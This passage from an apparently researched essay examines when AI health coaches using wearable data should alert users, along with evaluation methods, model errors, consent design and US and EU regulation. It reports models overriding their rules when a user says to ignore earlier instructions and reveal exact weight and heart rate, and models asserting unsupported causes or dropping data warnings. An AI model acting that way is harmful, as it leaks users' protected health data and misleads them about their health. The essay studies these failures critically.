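| Gemma-4-26b-a4b | 57% | 43% | 83-fold |
| Qwen3-30b-a3b | 58% | 52% | 49-fold |

Triggers improved recall for the two smaller models, lowered it for the two larger ones, and greatly reduced the cost for all four. But recall here is the share of anomalies the model reported out of those for which the trigger fired. If a trigger fired for 20 of the 47 anomalies and the model reported 18 of those 20, recall would be 90%, although the user would have heard about only 38% of all the anomalies.

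### Why injected anomalies can't test restraint

The coach should send a message for every anomaly in this test, so one that raised concerns at every opportunity would have perfect recall. A coach that polls every five minutes runs 288 analyses a day. If 1% of them led to a needless message, the user would get almost three a day, and recall would be no lower. The model that judged the answers also flagged unsupported concerns as false alarms, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many it flagged.

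Injected anomalies also leave out the hardest part of the decision. If a person's heart rate rises by six beats per minute after two glasses of wine, the coach has to decide whether the wine explains the rise. An injected anomaly has no such cause, because software replaced an ordinary reading with an extreme one. None of the public datasets labels real anomalies, so the researchers could not tell whether an alert about an unaltered reading was justified.

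Neither study measured false alarms over weeks of ordinary life. HiMe came closer, because nine people used it on their own devices for two months. They gave its unprompted messages an average rating of 4.56 out of 5 and said that reports on sleep and recovery drew their attention to data they had overlooked. But the participants were self-selected, and the study doesn't report how many messages they received or how many were needless.

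A better test would replay months of unaltered data from people who kept a diary and had medical follow-up. It would include many nights when the coach should send nothing, for example after a party or in the first week with a new watch. Developers could then compare coaches by net benefit.

Neither system uses a person's reactions to learn when to stay silent, and *VitalAgent* lists its fixed criteria as a limitation. Researchers have studied such learning mostly where the stakes are lower. PRISM, described earlier, offers help with coding and daily life, and ADAPT suggests exercise. Neither shows how a coach should learn to withhold health warnings, when wrongly withholding one may do far more harm than making an unwanted suggestion.

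### What evaluations of health agents reward

Google's published evaluations mostly assess the quality of an agent's answers and summaries, not the decision to send them. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's experimental Personal Health Agent, which Heydari and colleagues introduced in 2025, by connecting it to SensorFM, a model that predicts conditions such as hypertension from wearable data. SensorFM's training data match Google's description of the model behind Health Guardian.

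The agent wrote three health summaries for each of 31 real people. The first used only demographic and wearable data, the second added SensorFM's predictions to that data, and the third added the person's actual diagnoses and measurements instead of the predictions. Four clinicians rated every summary on harm, context, personalisation, justifiability and relevance, for a total of 1,860 ratings. Summaries with SensorFM's predictions scored higher on all five than those based on demographic and wearable data alone. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of summaries with actual diagnoses and measurements.

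The similar ratings are not fully reassuring, because SensorFM's predictions are imperfect and the clinicians may not have been able to tell when a summary relied on a wrong one. The agent also had to write a summary for every person, so the study could not give it credit for sending nothing. A summary that correctly found nothing worth mentioning might do well on harm and justifiability, but the clinicians would have little reason to rate it highly for personalisation.

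Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed RubricsTree, another Google Research evaluation method. Experts reviewed about 4,000 questions from users of a health agent and wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria and checks whether the answer meets them. The score is the weighted share of criteria met. Its scores agreed with those of a panel of six human experts far better than those of Google's earlier method (an intraclass correlation of 0.88 against 0.29), although only one of the six was a physician.

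This method suits detailed questions but could discourage restraint. The grader's prompt tells it to treat every answer "as if it contains a dangerous omission" and to penalise any that leaves out something useful. Suppose a healthy user asks whether anything is wrong, and the software selects eight equally weighted criteria, six of which each require the answer to mention a particular metric. A brief, correct "nothing unusual" might meet only the other two and score 25%, while a list of normal values could score 100%. Google has not yet published the criteria, so outsiders can't check whether any of them reward the brief answer.

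A grader's criteria matter more when developers use the grader to improve a model. Zhang and colleagues showed models which criteria their answers had failed, then told them to add whatever was missing and to delete or change only statements that the grader had called incorrect, unsafe or harmful. A true but needless remark would therefore survive the revision. The researchers also used RubricsTree scores to train small models, which raised their results on a separate medical benchmark by 40% to 67%. A coach trained this way might answer questions more completely, but the training would not teach it when to send no message.

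A longer simulation also gave the agent no credit for leaving a user alone, because every day included a conversation. In *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called HealthJev with 20 simulated users over 90 days. They scored memory, numerical accuracy, privacy, response to critical readings and whether the agent met the user's needs. A benchmark could reward restraint by including days on which clinicians who saw the same data would have sent nothing, and giving full marks for an empty output on those days.

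### How models misread personal data

*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence of errors. It tested nine models on 100 questions about ten simulated people, each with 45 days of data. In one condition, the model received all the raw data. In another, it used tools to fetch the data it selected. In the third, it used the researchers' AskWearables software, which does the calculations in tested code and returns a short result with warnings about data quality.

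The simulation shows how models can mistake noise for a real change. Asked whether HRV had changed over four weeks, the models answered correctly in only 44% of runs with raw data and 57% with tools. Eight of the ten people had no trend. The published figures imply that at least 36 of the 50 wrong results with raw data concerned these eight people, although in some runs the model failed to finish an answer. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B compared weekly averages and reported a decline in HRV data that had no trend.

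The models were right every time when they used AskWearables, but this comparison favours the software. AskWearables reports a trend only when the slope is clearly different from zero, which suits a test where most people have no trend. This doesn't excuse the models' wrong answers without the software, because a small slope that arises by chance is not a lasting change.

A user's question can also prompt a model to give an explanation that the data may not support. Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) describes an engineer who gave Claude calendar and heart rate data and asked which colleague was causing stress. Claude named one colleague as a "prime suspect". Even if no colleague had any effect, meetings with one of them would still have the highest average heart rate. With ten colleagues and a separate test at the 5% level for each, there would be about a 40% chance of at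 least one statistically significant result. Walking to a meeting or drinking coffee beforehand could also raise heart rate.

Explanations can still help. The same article describes a runner who found an HRV score of 60 more stressful than clarifying and now asks Claude what his data mean for his training. An explanation may reduce worry even if it is wrong, so a user's relief is not evidence that the coach was right.

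A model can also give different verdicts on the same data. Kodathala and colleagues asked six open-weight models 20 questions about sleep, five times each. The models answered 70% of the questions correctly all five times with raw data, and 88% with AskWearables. But one model did worse with AskWearables, dropping from 19 questions to 14, because a model can still misread a correct result.

Inconsistent answers are a particular problem for worried users who keep asking. If a coach wrongly calls an ordinary reading worrying 10% of the time, a user who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting that wrong answer at least once. The software can reduce this risk by storing its assessment and changing it only when there are new data or symptoms.

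The tests of VitalAgent, HiMe, SensorFM and AskWearables don't include a worried user who rejects a reassuring answer, so it is hard to judge whether coaches would give in to one. The nearest evidence is a privacy test in which a user told a scheduling assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and reveal exact weight and heart rate. When models had access to the raw data, they revealed protected values in 19 of 75 runs. The three frontier models almost never did so in any of the privacy tests. Some models therefore break a rule when a user tells them to, but this doesn't establish that they would change a health assessment.

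Missing context causes errors even when a model reads the numbers correctly. Liu and colleagues had models describe 16 people's fatigue, readiness and stress from their wearable data, then compared the descriptions with what the people had reported. The best model scored 46%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15%, although it correctly answered 94% of questions about the numbers. A coach should therefore ask users how they feel rather than infer it from their data.

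A coach can get some of the missing context by remembering earlier conversations. HealthJev scored 0.67 out of 1 in its simulation, compared with 0.51 for an agent without memory, but another agent with memory scored only 0.50. A wrong memory can also do harm. If a coach learns from a few evenings that alcohol explains a user's high readings, it may dismiss similar readings on the first night of an infection. HealthJev uses a small model to select which lessons to keep, and Li and colleagues report that the model's output matched the reference decision in 73.5% of test cases.

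A model may also ignore a warning it receives. AskWearables reported one person's step count with a note that three of seven days had no data and the true total was unknown. Llama 3.3 70B gave the partial total as the answer anyway. Across all nine models, when the data could not support an answer, the models' answers included this limitation in 31 of 45 runs with raw data and 41 of 45 with AskWearables.

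Newer and larger models make fewer of these mistakes. Given raw data, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 96% of the 100 questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 98%, compared with 63% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both frontier models also recognised every question that was unanswerable from the data. The errors therefore matter most for coaches that run smaller models to save money or keep data on the user's own hardware.

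Doing the calculations in separate code is a good safeguard for these smaller models, but it limits what a coach can answer. AskWearables raised Llama's score to 98%. On a different set of wearable questions, it lowered Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy from 67% to 52% and GPT-6.2 Astra's from 65% to 45%. Good results on simple questions don't show that a model can decide which changes to tell the user about.

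### When the user asks "Is anything wrong?"

When a user asks about changes in their data, the coach has to report what it found, including small deviations that did not justify an alert, and explain how uncertain their meaning is. Answering requires comparing data over time, which is harder than reading a current value. VitalAgent correctly answered 86% of questions about the current window, but only 56% of those about longer periods.

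The coach also needs a sensible definition of unusual. AskWearables calls a value "within usual" if it falls in the middle half of the person's recent readings, so half of all ordinary readings fall outside the usual range. With five independent metrics, a healthy user would have at least one outside it on 97% of days. A coach that read out every such label would seem to find something wrong almost every day. The coach can mention these values if the user wants details, but it should not present them as problems.

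For the user whose heart rate during sleep rose from 56 to 62 beats per minute on one night, a good answer might be:

> Your heart rate during sleep averaged 62 beats per minute last night, up from your usual 56 or so. A rise that large happens by chance about once every six weeks, and alcohol, a warm room or a late workout can also cause it. Your breathing rate and skin temperature were in their usual ranges. I can't tell from these readings whether you're getting ill. Do you feel unwell, or is something else worrying you? Chest pain or trouble breathing needs medical help right away.

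The coach gives the facts before asking its own question, so the user doesn't have to describe symptoms to get an answer. It also avoids telling the user "you're fine" or listing diseases. If no metric has changed, the coach should name the measurements it checked and add that a normal result doesn't rule out illness.

The reason for the question can change what the reading means. In the earlier example, the probability of infection after this rise was about 4%, too low for an alert about a cold. Suppose the user asks because they feel feverish, which by itself puts the probability at 10%. With the same heart rate reading and the same rates as before (30% of nights when an infection is starting, 2.3% of others), it becomes

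0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.023) = 59%

The coach was right to stay silent that morning and is right to suggest a thermometer and a home test now. It can explain that the new symptom changed its assessment, so the user doesn't suspect that it hid a warning.

If the user replies "Are you sure?", the coach should check whether it has missed anything. Worry alone doesn't make the reading more dangerous, so without new information the coach should repeat its assessment and say what would change it, such as a fever or a second night of high readings. It should not claim more certainty to calm the user, or find a new problem because the user seems to expect one. A user who is still worried can see a doctor, and the coach should never use normal readings to argue against it.

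The choice is harder when a user asks whether anything is wrong after choosing during setup not to hear about suspected untreatable conditions. The coach can ask whether the user now wants those findings included. It should respond this way to every user who made that choice, whether or not it has found anything, so that users can't infer a finding from the question. If the user says yes, the coach has to answer truthfully.

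## Consent, regulation and commercial incentives

If a user declines to hear about untreatable conditions, the coach's silence about them is the user's choice. When the coach stays silent about other changes, it is usually because of a threshold that the developer set without asking the user, and some people object to that on principle.

### The argument against silence

The readings come from the user's body, so the user has the best claim to them. People also differ in what they would do with a reading, and the company usually can't tell how a particular user would respond. A company that stays silent because the news might cause worry is deciding what an adult can bear. Doctors once kept cancer diagnoses from patients for the same reason, and few people would defend that now.

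Will Ahmed, the chief executive of WHOOP, used a similar argument to defend the company's blood pressure feature, writing in a post quoted by SGB Media that people are entitled to "safe, science-backed wellness information". WHOOP profits from the feature, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument supports giving users access to the information, but it doesn't show that an AI coach should interrupt them with it.

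Article 10 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, but "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". A silent coach respects the right to know, at least formally, because users can still see their data and the coach answers their questions truthfully.

That may not be enough in practice. The user whose average heart rate rose from 56 to 60.5 beats per minute over three months could see the rise in a chart, but only if they thought to look. If software has found a pattern that the user would probably miss, staying silent is close to withholding it.

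A company that reported every deviation would still have to choose the limits that define one. Even displaying data without alerts influences people. Timmerman Report's *Wellness Tech* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people's Apple Watches showed 40% fewer steps than they had taken. After four weeks, these people felt worse, ate worse and had higher blood pressure than people who saw their true counts. True readings might not have this effect, but the experiment suggests that a displayed number can affect health. Since the company will influence the user whatever it does, it should let the user choose in advance which changes to be told about.

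### Incidental findings and the right not to know

Doctors face a related problem with incidental findings, which are results unrelated to a test's purpose, such as a spot on the lung in a scan for a broken rib. *Anticipate and Communicate*, a December 2013 report by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, addressed such findings in medical care, research and tests sold directly to consumers. According to The Scientist's *The Right to Know—or Not*, the commission proposed that doctors, researchers and companies anticipate what they might find and tell people beforehand. *New recommendations on how to ethically manage findings*, an article about the commission's work, calls the obligations of consumer companies unclear and still developing.

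*Ethical Challenges With Smartwatch-Based Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* notes that a watch can screen people who don't know it is recording their heart rhythm. The paper recommends telling users what false results could lead to, which further tests might follow and what else those tests might reveal. This advice suits the tests that follow an alert.

The analogy with incidental findings is weaker for the deviations themselves. A radiologist who happens to see a spot on the lung was looking for something else, whereas an AI health coach is designed to detect deviations. Users may reasonably expect to hear about the things they bought the device to monitor.

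The right not to know also depends on there being something to know. A doctor can examine a spot on the lung with a second scan, but one night with a heart rate of 62 beats per minute instead of 56 is usually ordinary variation, and a user who never hears about it has missed very little.

A patient consents to a single scan, usually after talking to someone who can explain the result, whereas a watch owner may consent to years of readings by tapping through a setup screen in a minute.

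### A workable consent scheme

A coach can offer choices by type of finding, with a default for users who skip the question.

| Type of finding | Default | What the user can choose instead |
|---|---|---|
| Small or brief deviation | Record it in a log | A monthly summary or a notification |
| Lasting, unexplained change | Ask one question | A monthly summary or the log only |
| Suspected treatable condition, from a validated detector | Notify once | No notification, after an explanation of what the user might miss |
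| Suspected untreatable condition | Do not run the detector | Turn the detector on |
| Possible emergency | Sound an alarm, and call for help if the wearer does not respond | No automatic calls |

Leaving the detector for untreatable conditions off means that the company never holds a finding the user hasn't agreed to receive.

Emergency alarms should sound even if the user has turned off every other message. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* argues that such detectors need their own ethical analysis, partly because someone has to act on an alarm immediately. An unconscious wearer can't consent, so the coach has to rely on a choice the wearer made earlier. Article 9 of the Council of Europe convention similarly requires doctors to take a patient's previously expressed wishes into account.

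Calling for help by default is defensible only if false calls are rare. Google made its breathing emergency feature opt-in, which protects emergency services from some false calls but leaves out everyone who never turns it on. Hup and colleagues estimated two false calls per wearer each year for cardiac arrest detection, and a detector with that rate should also be opt-in.

The log lists what the coach noticed but did not announce. An entry might read:

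> 14 March: Your heart rate during sleep averaged 62, up from your usual 56. Your other readings were in their usual ranges. We sent no message because single nights like this are common and usually harmless.

The log should have no badge or notification, or it would become another kind of alert. In the earlier example with five metrics, a healthy user could have entries for about 76 nights a year, so the log should group entries by month and show how many to expect by chance. Some users will check the log anxiously, so they should be able to hide it.

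One objection to letting users choose their alerts in advance is that they can't foresee how they will feel. Someone who asks for every alert while healthy may find the first one frightening, and someone who declines them all may regret it after a late diagnosis. This is a good reason not to treat a choice made during setup as final, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose, because the company knows even less about how the user will feel.

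To make the choice less hypothetical, the coach can show the user two entries from the log after a month and ask whether they would have wanted a message about either. It can ask again every year, on a fixed date so that the user doesn't take the question as a sign that it has found something.

These remedies work well for small deviations, because a user who dislikes the messages can turn them off, but less well for untreatable conditions, because nobody can unlearn a diagnosis. Silence is the safer default for untreatable conditions, since a user who has declined to be told can still change their mind. For treatable conditions, the coach should tell the user by default, because someone who changes their mind late may miss their best chance of treatment.

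### What American rules allow a coach to say

In the United States, a coach's wording helps determine whether the product is a medical device. Congress has excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from that category if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 6 January, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The agency also doesn't intend to enforce device rules for other low-risk wellness products. The guidance is not binding on the agency or the public.

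Under the guidance, a wellness wearable may display values, trends and personal baselines and relate them to sleep, stress or recovery. It loses its wellness status if its advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, if its alerts recommend specific clinical action, or if its maker claims "medical grade" accuracy.

The product may still notify a user that "evaluation by a healthcare professional may be helpful" when a reading is outside the range appropriate for wellness use. The notification has to meet four conditions:

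- It does not name a disease or medical condition.
- It does not describe the reading as abnormal, pathological or diagnostic.
- It contains no clinical thresholds, diagnoses or treatment recommendations.
- It is not part of ongoing alerts or monitoring intended to manage a disease.

The earlier heart rate message that began "WARNING: Abnormal heart rate!" fails the first two conditions. The calmer version names no disease, but its advice to book a routine check-up might count as recommending a specific clinical action. A cautious company could write "a check-up may be helpful" instead. It might also delete the estimate that 5 in 100 such people have a condition that needs treatment, although that estimate helps the user most in judging how serious the rise is.

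The conditions therefore discourage frightening messages but also make useful ones vaguer. A wellness product that detects signs of possible hypertension can't name it, so the user may not know to take a cuff reading. Apple obtained FDA clearance for its hypertension notification, which can name hypertension and explain how to check for it.

These rules are harder to apply to conversation. A user who asks whether a raised heart rate could come from a thyroid problem needs an answer that mentions the thyroid. A strict reading of the guidance could treat that answer as a reference to a specific disease, though the guidance allows some references to disease, such as a claim that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products.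 A company could protect itself by having its coach refuse such questions, but users would then lose the truthful answers that make the coach's silence about detected changes acceptable.

### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP's wristband estimates blood pressure each morning, after the wearer has calibrated it once with a cuff. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, the FDA told the company that this feature was a medical device and needed authorisation. WHOOP had argued that the feature was wellness software.

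The agency replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, however the feature is labeled. It cited the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge as further evidence of a medical purpose. WHOOP's disclaimers did not change this conclusion. The agency also had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

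The letter also said the feature was too risky to fall under the wellness policy. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then attribute a high reading at the doctor's office to nerves and go without treatment.

Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, objects that bathroom scales would be medical devices by the same logic, because weight is associated with diagnosing obesity. This criticism of "inherent association" is fair, but it doesn't address the safety concern. A scale measures weight directly, while the wristband estimates blood pressure from other signals and can be wrong without the user noticing.

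WHOOP refused to disable its blood pressure feature, as Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports. The January 2026 guidance then included a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure among its examples of acceptable wellness products, provided its values are validated. A manufacturer's own testing can count as validation. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the dispute on 17 June, but it applies only to the feature as WHOOP had modified it, not to later changes or other products.

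According to Android Authority's *FDA finally backs down with its blood pressure complaints against this wearable*, WHOOP agreed to remove labels that described blood pressure as normal or elevated. A company spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the changes were "purely visual". If so, the estimates are no more accurate than before. Without the word "normal", a falsely low estimate is less likely to reassure users, but it can still reassure those who look up what the numbers mean.

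### The European position

European rules also depend on what the maker intends. Recital 19 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation says that software intended for lifestyle and well-being purposes is not a medical device. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) counts a smartwatch app as a medical device if its maker intends it to detect arrhythmia and send alarms about irregular heartbeats. This guidance isn't binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

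The EU's definition of a medical purpose explicitly includes predicting and monitoring disease, so a coach sold as a way to predict infections would probably count as a medical device. The risk of harm doesn't affect whether software is a device, so a company can't avoid the EU rules by showing that its disease alerts are low-risk.

A feature's regulatory status can differ between markets. Thng notes that Google's breathing emergency detector has a CE mark, which allows it to be sold as a device in the EU, but that the FDA has neither cleared nor evaluated it.

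The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a proposal to simplify the European rules and speed up access to new devices while keeping patient safety the highest priority. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the European Commission wants to match software's risk class more closely to its clinical risk. According to the Council of the EU, the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

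### Disclaimers and implied diseases

Google's announcement of Health Guardian shows how a wellness feature can imply a disease while disclaiming any intent to diagnose it. Thng writes that persistently higher blood pressure can damage the heart and kidneys, and that many people don't notice when theirs rises. The announcement suggests confirming a pattern with a home monitor or consulting a professional. But a footnote states that the feature is "not a prescreener for hypertension" and is not intended to diagnose any disease. In Japan and Mexico, Google calls the same trends "vascular stress".

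A user who has read this and then gets a notification about a higher trend will reasonably suspect hypertension. In practice, the notification works as a screening result, even though the feature is not for screening according to the footnote. A rule based on stated purpose can therefore leave the user with two incompatible messages, though this doesn't show that Google has broken any rule.

Henry's *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated* reports that John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, compares wellness products to dietary supplements. Supplements carry disclaimers too, but studies suggest that consumers may still assume they are better validated than they are. Whyte proposes regulating wellness products partly by what they do, with stricter standards for those that give individual physiological insights or influence decisions about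 seeking care. The stricter standards would cover most AI health coaches, and a company couldn't avoid them just by changing a label.

The disclaimer can also fail the user at the doctor's office. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, describes making an appointment because of wearable data. Doctors, nurses and a paramedic dismissed the data as unreliable, and their own tests found nothing wrong. This is one person's experience, but clinicians have little reason to trust an alert if its maker has not published how often it is right.

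### What companies gain from speaking

WHOOP advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights" while arguing that its blood pressure feature was not medical. Karow found that WHOOP sold the feature in its most expensive subscription tier, alongside features the FDA had cleared as medical. Android Authority reports that this tier starts at $359 a year. Google also charges for its coach.

It is harder to show that such incentives affect how often a coach sends messages. Boxall calls AI wellness features a "subtle scare tactic" to sell upgrades, but offers no evidence of companies' intentions. The suspicion is plausible because a silent coach gives subscribers little sign that they are getting anything for their money, and notifications get people to open apps. But too many messages can drive subscribers away. Google let users hide its coach after complaints, and Apple's Vitals app doesn't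 alert users to single outliers.

Fear of liability probably also encourages companies to speak, although this too is an inference. After a stroke, a lawyer or journalist can find the patient's old readings and ask why the watch gave no warning. A thousand people who each spent an evening worrying about an alert are unlikely to sue or make the news.

In the earlier case, a correct alert does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, which gives a threshold of 10%. If the company gives the benefit its full weight but bears only a tenth of the harm from false alerts, its own threshold is 0.1 / (9 + 0.1), or about 1%. It would then accept about 90 false alerts for each correct one instead of nine.

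Device regulation discourages companies from naming a disease in an alert, but only weakly discourages them from sending one. A company that wants to avoid both blame for staying silent and the cost of FDA clearance therefore has a reason to send vague alerts that recommend seeing a professional. Google's and WHOOP's documents don't show that either company chose its wording for this reason.

Publishing how many alerts a product sends, and how many turn out to be right, would make needless worry easier to see. Whyte's proposals for independent validation and standard disclosure would help. The log would help too, but it could also become evidence against the company, since it would show exactly what the coach detected before a missed diagnosis. Few companies are likely to keep such a log unless regulators require it of their competitors as well.
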